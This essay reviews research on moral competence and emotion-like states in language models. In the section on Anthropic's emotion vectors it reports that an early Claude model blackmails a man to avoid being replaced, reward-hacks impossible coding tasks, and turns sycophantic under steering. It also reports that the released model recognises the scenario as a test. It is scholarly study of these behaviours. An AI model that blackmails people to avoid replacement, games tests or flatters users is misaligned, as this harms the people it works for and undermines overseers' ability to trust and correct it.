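The chatbot's advice about smacking could come from having grasped that smacking hurts children, or from having met the same question many times. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish *moral performance*, the ability to give morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to give them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May, the rationalist philosopher, is a co-author, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

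Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing models for moral competence. The first, which they call the *facsimile problem*, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. The second is that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral. The third is that people in different parts of the world reasonably disagree about what is appropriate. They recommend combining tests designed to expose imitation with others designed to confirm competence.

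*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines "competence" differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. This definition, like that of Haas and colleagues, does not mention feeling. However, a model that always advised against smacking because it had memorised the answer might qualify as competent under this definition, but not under theirs.

Most existing tests could not distinguish between these models. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, published from 2020 to mid-2025. All but one tested whether models reach particular verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only 33 required a justification. Sixty-six used fixed sets of cases, which may be in a newer model's training data.

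Nearly all the papers also selected the relevant facts for the model. A typical question might say that a father slapped his son for spilling milk. A harder test would supply a month of a family's messages about shopping, football and school, with one remark about a bruise, and check whether the model could pick it out. Snoswell and colleagues found one paper that gave models unfiltered information like this, and three that tested whether models could identify when they needed more information. Their search ended in July 2025, and some newer tests go further. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), for example, assesses a model's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

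Researchers can also look beyond a model's verdict by changing one feature of a case and checking whether the answer changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which someone could achieve something good by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, with details such as "terrified screams", and a third replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. Each model answered every version 60 times, with the questions and options arranged differently to cancel out the effects of wording and order.

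Most models followed the rule in the original dilemmas. The rewritten versions usually made them 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it, and models that started out strict shifted about as much as the others. Letting some models reason at length before answering made little difference.

Sauter and Schirmer also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Family ties shifted people's answers most, by 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and explicit benefits at 8.3. For most of the models, explicit benefits had the largest effect. How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether the same factors would shift its answers in similar ways. One small model matched people's answers in only 35 per cent of the original dilemmas, but its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated fairly closely with theirs (0.61).

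Reading about screams changed the models' judgments, though they had never heard any. A model may have learned that people in stories tend to break rules when someone is screaming. Or it may treat screams as evidence of severe suffering, which would be relevant to the judgment and a sign of competence. We can't tell which from the size of the shift, and the same is true of the people in the survey.

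### Condemning an act and helping with it

Haidt's method gives a similar result. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports a test of three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5) on harmless but offensive acts like those Haidt had presented to Americans and Brazilians. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people do. As in Haidt's study, judgements of wrongness could be predicted from how much an act would bother someone, but not from how harmful it seemed.

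If this pattern proved affect in people, it would also prove it in the models. A simpler explanation is that the models reproduce a connection found throughout human writing, where people who describe an act as revolting usually go on to call it wrong. That explains the models' answers without showing that they feel anything. It also doesn't weaken Haidt's account of people, because feelings may be the reason people write this way.

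In a second study, the researchers asked GPT-5 for help with such acts. It consistently condemned the acts but often helped anyway. It always refused comparison requests that were openly malicious. The researchers conclude that moral evaluations do not reliably limit what language models do, especially when an act harms nobody.

GPT-5's behaviour could also be reasonable. A librarian may find a book disgusting and still lend it because she thinks adults should choose what they read. A model that helps with harmless acts it condemns, and refuses harmful ones, may be applying a similar principle. Researchers could test this by first asking the model whether it is wrong to help someone do something distasteful but harmless, then comparing its answer with what it does.

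In other cases, a model's behaviour plainly contradicts its own description of that behaviour. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1, a fairly small model made by Meta, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It replied that it would not respond to them, but when asked to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it wrote the argument. Snoswell and colleagues regard such gaps as common, and think that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour.

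Pres and colleagues suggest that the model broke its rule because of how it was trained, which is a more ordinary explanation than that it didn't care about the rule. Developers usually train a model to give a good response to each prompt separately. A question about the model's rules and a request for an essay are separate prompts, and nothing in the training rewards the model for making its two answers agree.

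Researchers have tested a way to train a model so that its stated moral rules match its behaviour. The model states a rule in one conversation and answers a request in another, without access to the first. Several copies of the model, each told to judge from a different ethical theory, then score how well the answer fits the rule, and training rewards a good fit. The researchers can apply the reward to the answer, so that the model learns to follow the rule it stated, or to the stated rule, so that it learns to describe what it does.

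Both methods worked. Training the behaviour cut the model's failure rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent, without making it refuse many more harmless requests. After the explanations were trained, a second model could predict refusals from the stated rules 92 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent. But a model can also become consistent by stating that it will write discriminatory essays. Consistency is a moral improvement only if the rule is good, and rewarding consistency does not guarantee that.

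Pres and colleagues also showed that a model can follow a pattern it can't describe. They trained a model to imitate tosses of 100 coins, each with its own name and bias towards heads. They told it the bias of half the coins and showed it only tosses of the rest. It learned to produce about the right share of heads for the coins in the second group, but was bad at stating what that share was. After consistency training with 40 of those coins, its reports about ten others improved from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 would mean perfect reports, and 0 would mean reports no better than giving the average bias every time. Before that training, the model was somewhat like Haidt's volunteers with the dummy pill, who acted on an influence they couldn't identify.

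The HarmBench result counts against treating every broken rule as a sign of missing emotion, because the researchers nearly closed the gap without trying to add anything like guilt. Plenty of people with normal feelings also break rules they state. However, the result doesn't show that emotion would be useless to a model. People have no engineer to reward them for keeping their word, but the discomfort of breaking it may partly serve the same purpose.

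## Whether machines need something like emotion to behave morally

Language models may have a counterpart to the discomfort that keeps people to their word, because what a model learns about fear and guilt from human writing may also affect how it behaves as a chatbot. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the company's leading models.

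### Finding and steering emotion vectors

As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. To match activations to emotions, the researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without naming it. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also occur in unemotional dialogues. The result is an *emotion vector*, a direction in which the activations move when that emotion is relevant.

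The emotion vectors seem to track meaning as well as wording. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The vectors' activity changed with the dose.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened the vectors while the model worked, a technique called *steering*. Steering replaces the activations h with h + sNv, where N is the activations' typical size, v is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, and s is the strength of the steering. A strength of 0.05 pushes the activations towards the emotion by a twentieth of their typical size, and a strength of −0.05 pushes them equally far away.

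One test was a version of the Kyle scenario, in which an AI can use a man's affair to blackmail him into not replacing it. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognises the scenario as a test and never blackmails him. In another test, they asked the model to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible without cheating. The model could say that this was impossible, or it could cheat by writing a program that passed the tests but would give wrong answers on other lists. Developers call this *reward hacking*. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the model misbehaved, with steering at a strength of 0.05.

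| Behaviour | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailing Kyle | 22 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| Cheating on the list program | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

On seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered strongly away from desperation and about 70 per cent of the time when steered strongly towards it. When steered towards desperation, it often cheated without sounding desperate, so a developer who read only its output would have missed the cause.

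Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effects did not depend only on whether the mood was good or bad. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot of anger made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten Kyle with. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed few of its usual moral reservations.

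Warm emotions caused problems too. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear, and steering away from them made it harsher. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally suggested that he was remembering only the paintings that matched later events, but with strong steering towards "loving" it called his ability a "profound gift".

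Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has *functional emotions*. They mean that it behaves like a person influenced by an emotion, and that internal representations of the emotion help produce this behaviour. They explicitly don't claim that it feels anything.

### Whether these states are emotions

Even the claim about function may be too strong. Goldenberg and Gross, psychologists who study emotion, argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that emotions have at least two functions in living things. They help a creature interpret its situation, and they reorganise how it deals with it. When a woman hears footsteps behind her at night, her attention narrows, she decides faster and her body gets ready to run, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross find partial evidence of the first function in Claude but think the second is largely missing,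 because the vectors affect what the model writes in the same way as any other feature of the conversation.

Sofroniew and colleagues accept that Claude's emotion vectors follow whichever emotion matters most for the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Because the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation, it may call up the same emotion repeatedly without staying in one emotional state.

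Goldenberg and Gross also object that each emotion has one consistent vector in Claude, although brain activity in people varies a good deal from one instance of fear to the next. They suspect that the researchers found the model's *concept* of fear. The suspicion is reasonable, but the consistency is weak evidence for it. Averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single vector for fear however much the stories differ, and might hide a lot of variety in the model.

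They don't require a body or consciousness for emotion. In their view, a crowd facing a threat can have a collective fear if its members together pay more attention to the threat and decide faster. They would say a language model had emotions if its emotion-like states caused lasting changes of this kind across several of its processes. Researchers could look for these changes by steering a model towards fear and measuring which parts of a long document it then draws on.

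Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that Claude's emotion concepts do real causal work but denies that they give it a character. Character in this sense is a stable set of emotional dispositions, and it has three requirements:

- *Bodily regulation.* Something must matter to the system's own survival or ability to act, as a battery level matters to a robot. A sentence saying that the battery is low is not enough, because a later sentence can contradict it. A flat battery stops the robot whatever anyone writes.
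- *Continuity over time.* Past events must change how the system now evaluates things. A stored transcript that the system can look up does not do this by itself.
- *An integrated self-model.* The system must connect its history and its values to itself, so that it can be ashamed of what *it* did.

Zare borrows from Aristotle a distinction between a virtuous person and one who merely controls himself. Suppose two men hand in a lost wallet, one who never wanted to keep it and one who badly wanted to but resisted. We would trust the first man more to do the same when he was tired and nobody was looking. The distinction matters for the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never blackmailed Kyle but also identified the scenario as a test. Its good behaviour there is therefore weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

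Requiring continuity may be too demanding. K.C., the patient who could not relive any event from his life, was still friendly and cooperative. Zare could answer that experience had shaped his character before the accident and that his brain kept the results. But a model might also keep the results of its training without remembering any of it, and we would need to know why that doesn't count. Requiring bodily regulation is risky, as Zare recognises, because a machine with a stake in its own survival may protect itself at other people's expense. The model that blackmailed Kyle most often was desperate and facing replacement.

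### Emotional words in the question

Emotions that users mention can also shift a model's moral verdicts. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took thousands of short first-person accounts and added an emotion to each. In one, the narrator buys a pedigree puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. The new versions begin "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" and are otherwise the same. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

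The accounts came from two datasets, one of which contained 4,678 everyday situations on which people disagree. In these situations, positive emotions usually made the models more approving and negative ones less so. The most sensitive model, the small Qwen-3-8B, moved up by 1.21 points on average for positive emotions and down by 1.15 for negative ones. GPT-5.1 moved by only 0.12 and 0.24. Remorse, though a negative emotion, made the models more lenient.

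The other dataset contained 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four. A woman might say she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, which is reasonable, or because she cheated on him, which isn't. With a negative emotion added to all four claims, the small Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20 per cent of the groups, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-5.1. Larger models generally shifted less, though not in exact order of size.

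Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of the everyday situations. On average, they were slightly more approving when the narrator had a negative emotion, perhaps because they took it as a sign of difficult circumstances. Only one of the four showed the pattern common among the models. Four people are too few to show how people in general respond.

These results show that emotional words influence the models' verdicts, but not that the verdicts depend on emotion, because the models had no trouble rating the original accounts, which mentioned no emotion. The experiments in which people judged thefts beside a bad smell had the same limitation. The results for the models have a further limitation, because the joy or remorse is the narrator's, whereas the smell disgusted the person judging. A model could take a narrator's remorse into account, as a magistrate does, without having any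 emotion of its own.

The steering experiments come closer to changing the judge's own state, but adding desperation to a model doesn't show that it needs desperation either. Steering away from nervousness made the model less scrupulous, so this looks more like a test of whether its scruples depend on nervousness. But subtracting the vector can also push the model towards the opposite extreme, and the model did become unusually confident. Overconfidence could explain the blackmail just as well as a lack of nervousness could.

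### What Haidt and Prinz could say about Claude

Claude may have something close to the affective valence that Haidt's definition of a moral intuition requires. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities. It strongly preferred being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the more Claude tended to prefer it (r = 0.71), and steering towards "hostile" while Claude read about an activity weakened its preference for that activity. These states are reasonable candidates for affect if affect can be an automatic evaluation that nobody feels. But Haidt later held that an intuition has to be a feeling, and nothing in the experiment shows that Claude has feelings.

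The answer is clearer on Prinz's theory. He thinks an emotion is the perception of changes in one's own body, and Claude has no heartbeat or muscles. So on his view, Claude's "angry" vector isn't anger, and a disposition to activate it isn't a sentiment. When Claude says that hitting is wrong, it is at most reporting other people's values, as an anthropologist or a Vulcan might, rather than making an ordinary moral judgement.

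Someone could keep Prinz's idea that a moral belief is a disposition to have emotions and drop his view that emotions are bodily. This functional account would identify an emotion by when it occurs and what it does. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a user who asked for ways to keep low-income young people spending money on a mobile game with elements of chance. Claude's "angry" vector was active while Claude worked out how the plan would exploit them, and became less active as Claude refused. That resembles Ruth's anger when she learned that her firm was underpaying a woman. If a "guilty" state also appeared when Claude itself had exploited someone, and made Claude try to put things right, Claude would have much of the structure that Prinz calls disapprobation.

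The "angry" vector also becomes active when Claude reads about an angry character in a story, so it may represent only that the request is of a kind that makes people angry. Nor does its activity during the refusal show whether it helped cause the refusal. To find out, researchers could weaken the vector and check whether Claude became more willing to help with the game or less inclined to call the plan wrong.

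Prinz's view that a mental state represents whatever it is set up to be triggered by makes the first difficulty worse. Pretraining set up Claude's vector to become active wherever anger helps predict the next words, including in many passages where nobody has done anything wrong. Later training, which rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, may have given the vector a second function, but this would need evidence.

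### Whether a moral agent must be able to suffer

Some philosophers think that no arrangement of functional states would be enough to make a machine a moral agent. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that only a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure and pain, can be a moral agent. She imagines *moral zombies*, which act exactly as we do but feel nothing. They give to charity and apologise when they hurt someone, but have never felt guilt or pain. She thinks algorithms are partly like these zombies.

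Her main argument can be set out in steps:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, one has to care about something because one understands why it matters.
3. To understand why it matters that an act hurts someone, one has to know from experience what pain is like.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with heavy shopping and carries it for her. Véliz says the woman's aching arms don't give the robot a reason to help, because it has no desire to relieve them and no idea what an aching arm feels like. In her view, the robot is following an instruction, and its "values" are at most items on a list, with numbers showing their priority.

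Véliz wrote this before chatbots became common, and one of her supporting claims is now hard to defend. She says you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. A user can now tell a chatbot that the man who struck his colleague on the back was trying to stop him choking, and the chatbot will withdraw its criticism. Véliz could reply that the chatbot is only responding to more text and still doesn't care about either man. Her argument would then depend on whether the chatbot cares, which its ability to change its mind for reasons doesn't establish.

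The claim about experience is also open to doubt. People born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that burning someone is cruel. But they have suffered in other ways, so they show only that a moral agent needn't have felt the particular kind of harm in question. *Are current AIs moral agents?* rejects Véliz's requirement and holds that moral agency does not necessarily involve sentience. It still concludes that current AIs are not moral agents, because they can't bear moral responsibility.

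A defender of this view can distinguish being responsible for an action from being able to apply a moral principle correctly, though the two usually go together in people. If a hospital's software wrongly denies a patient treatment, it makes little sense to blame or punish the software, and someone at the hospital or the software company should answer for it. That may be a good reason to deny that the software is a moral agent, but it might still be able to apply a moral principle correctly.

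By definition, Véliz's zombies behave just as well as we do. Her argument is therefore about whether a machine deserves praise or blame, and it gives no reason to expect an unfeeling machine to behave badly.

### Making one agent's hunger count for another

Some researchers want to build a kind of concern for others directly into machines. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tried this with simulated agents far simpler than language models. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can't reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at every step. The Possessor can eat the food or pass it to the Partner.

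The Possessor learns from rewards, which it gets whenever its *drive* falls. Drive measures how far it is from the state it is meant to maintain. The researchers defined drive as D = −ln P and set P at 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. Drive is therefore about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so going from low energy to high reduces it by about 2.94.

Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. If the Possessor passes the food, it gains nothing and runs a 10 per cent risk of becoming hungry, so it does better to eat. Letting it see that the Partner is hungry changes nothing, because the Partner's hunger has no effect on its reward. Yoshida and Man then added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

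D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

Passing the food now reduces the total by half of 2.94, or 1.47. The risk of hunger adds only a tenth of 2.94 on average, or about 0.29, so sharing is the better choice.

The simulation results fit this arithmetic. Possessors that could only observe the Partner's energy rarely kept both agents alive for long. Possessors with the shared drive did, but if they couldn't also see the Partner's energy, they handed over food whether or not it was needed. Those that could see it gave more selectively.

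In a harder version, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions and infer the Partner's hunger from its expression, represented by five numbers. The Possessor first learned how its own energy affected its expression, then read the Partner's expression in the same way. Both agents survived for about 350 steps on average when the Possessor only inferred the Partner's hunger, and for 2,147 when the inferred hunger also affected its drive. When the Possessor had the shared drive and also received the inferred hunger as information, both agents survived for over 2,600 steps.

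The simplest version proves little, because the researchers designed the reward so that a selfish agent had no reason to share. But it clearly illustrates the difference between knowing that someone is hungry and being moved by it, and a designer can provide one without the other. Like the Possessor in its first position, many people with psychopathy seem to recognize that others are suffering but care little about it.

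A shared drive is also much less than a moral principle. The Possessor doesn't think it wrong to let the Partner starve, and would stop feeding it if the designers changed 0.5 to zero. It may also go wrong when its reward depends on what it infers. If making the Partner *look* well fed were easier than feeding it, the reward would favour deception. An agent that understands others by comparing them with itself might also misread a partner whose expressions work differently. Prinz would also object that empathy is a poor guide to morality, and would rather build in something like anger and guilt.

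Another approach is to teach empathetic behaviour from examples. In *EmpathyAgent*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 situations with plans for how a robot or similar agent might respond helpfully to someone's feelings. The task was hard for current models, but training the small model Llama3-8B on the examples showed some promise of improving its performance. This method teaches a model considerate actions without making anyone's distress part of its reward.

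### The case for principles without emotion

A rationalist could draw the opposite lesson from the experiments on Claude. Desperation made the model cheat, and affection made it flatter a man who was probably deluded. If emotion-like states have these effects, we might prefer a machine that applied good principles and had no such states. Its rating of a claim wouldn't depend on whether the speaker was proud or afraid, and panic wouldn't lead it to blackmail anyone.

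Such a machine might be brittle. Anthropic's narrowly trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations, and people with VMPFC damage judge oddly when rules conflict. Emotions may help by drawing attention to something that no rule mentions. For example, a nurse may feel uneasy about a patient's cheerful husband before she can say why, and so ask a question that isn't on her form.

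Neither comparison settles whether machines need something like emotion to behave morally. The narrowly trained model had emotion vectors, so a lack of them can't explain its failures. The patients lost other abilities along with their emotions. A machine that has learned the reasons for its principles, as well as the words, might extend those principles to new cases without emotion.

GPT-5.1's ratings shifted only slightly, and Saim and Jiang leave open whether this is a strength, because irrelevant emotion didn't affect the model, or a weakness, because the model missed relevant emotion. To find out, researchers could compare its ratings in cases where an emotion should matter and cases where it shouldn't. A man who feels joy while shouting at his son is worse than one who feels remorse, but his mood is irrelevant if he is returning a library book. A good judge would respond to the emotion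 only in the first case.

### What each view recommends for training

On Prinz's bodily account, training on text cannot give a model ordinary moral judgements, so developers should treat the model as a reporter of human values and train it to report them accurately, including whose values they are. A model without a body would count against this account if it kept to a principle after everyone around it had abandoned the principle, and revised it only for good reasons, since a mere reporter would have abandoned it too. Prinz could still call the model's judgements "psychological exotica", but developers could then learn very little from his theory about how a machine without emotions will behave.

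A functional sentimentalist would train the emotion-like states themselves. Sofroniew and colleagues, who don't commit to sentimentalism, suggest aiming for a balance, so that a model can disagree with a user and still be warm. They would choose pretraining texts that show people and AIs handling emotions well, and would monitor a working model for signs of desperation. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* compares such work to psychiatric monitoring. Sofroniew and colleagues also warn against simply punishing a model for expressing negative emotions, because it might learn to hide them. A functional sentimentalist should change her mind if researchers removed the states corresponding to anger and guilt and the model still judged and behaved just as well.

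Zare's view favours agents that have something at stake, learn from their own history and keep their values when instructions and incentives change. It would be much less appealing if models without these features behaved well under pressure for years, including when they had no sign that anyone was testing them. Training on health conversations improved OpenAI's model in other areas, which is a small step towards such a result but doesn't show stability over years.

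If Véliz is right that no machine without sentience can be responsible for what it does, developers should train such machines to be safe and make sure that particular people answer for their mistakes. Good behaviour by a machine wouldn't refute her, because the zombies she imagines, which feel nothing, behave well too. She would have to reconsider if someone could show that a being that had never felt anything understood why suffering matters, though it is hard to say what would show this.

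Those who favour artificial empathy would make other people's welfare part of an agent's reward. Their approach would look much weaker if agents learned to fake the signs of welfare, neglected anyone unlike themselves, or did no better than agents trained on rules alone. Rationalists would instead train a model on principles, the reasons for them and a wide range of cases, and reward it for ignoring irrelevant emotions. They would have to reconsider if these models did well on familiar cases but failed on new ones, and if restoring emotion-like states corrected the failures.

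Researchers could test several of these views together by removing the emotion vectors from one copy of a model before its moral training and from another copy afterwards. They can't do this to people, but the comparison resembles the one between patients who lost normal emotion in infancy and those who lost it in middle age. To remove a vector v without pushing the model towards the opposite emotion, researchers would replace the activations h with h − (h·v)v, which removes only their component along v. If models need the emotion vectors to learn morality but not to apply it, only the first copy should judge badly. If they need the vectors when they make moral judgements, both copies should.

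The result would still need interpretation. The first copy might do well because it developed new emotion representations during training. Or it might do badly because it no longer understood that being hit is frightening. It would then have lost knowledge about people that any moral theory requires, and its failure wouldn't show that it needed an emotion of its own.
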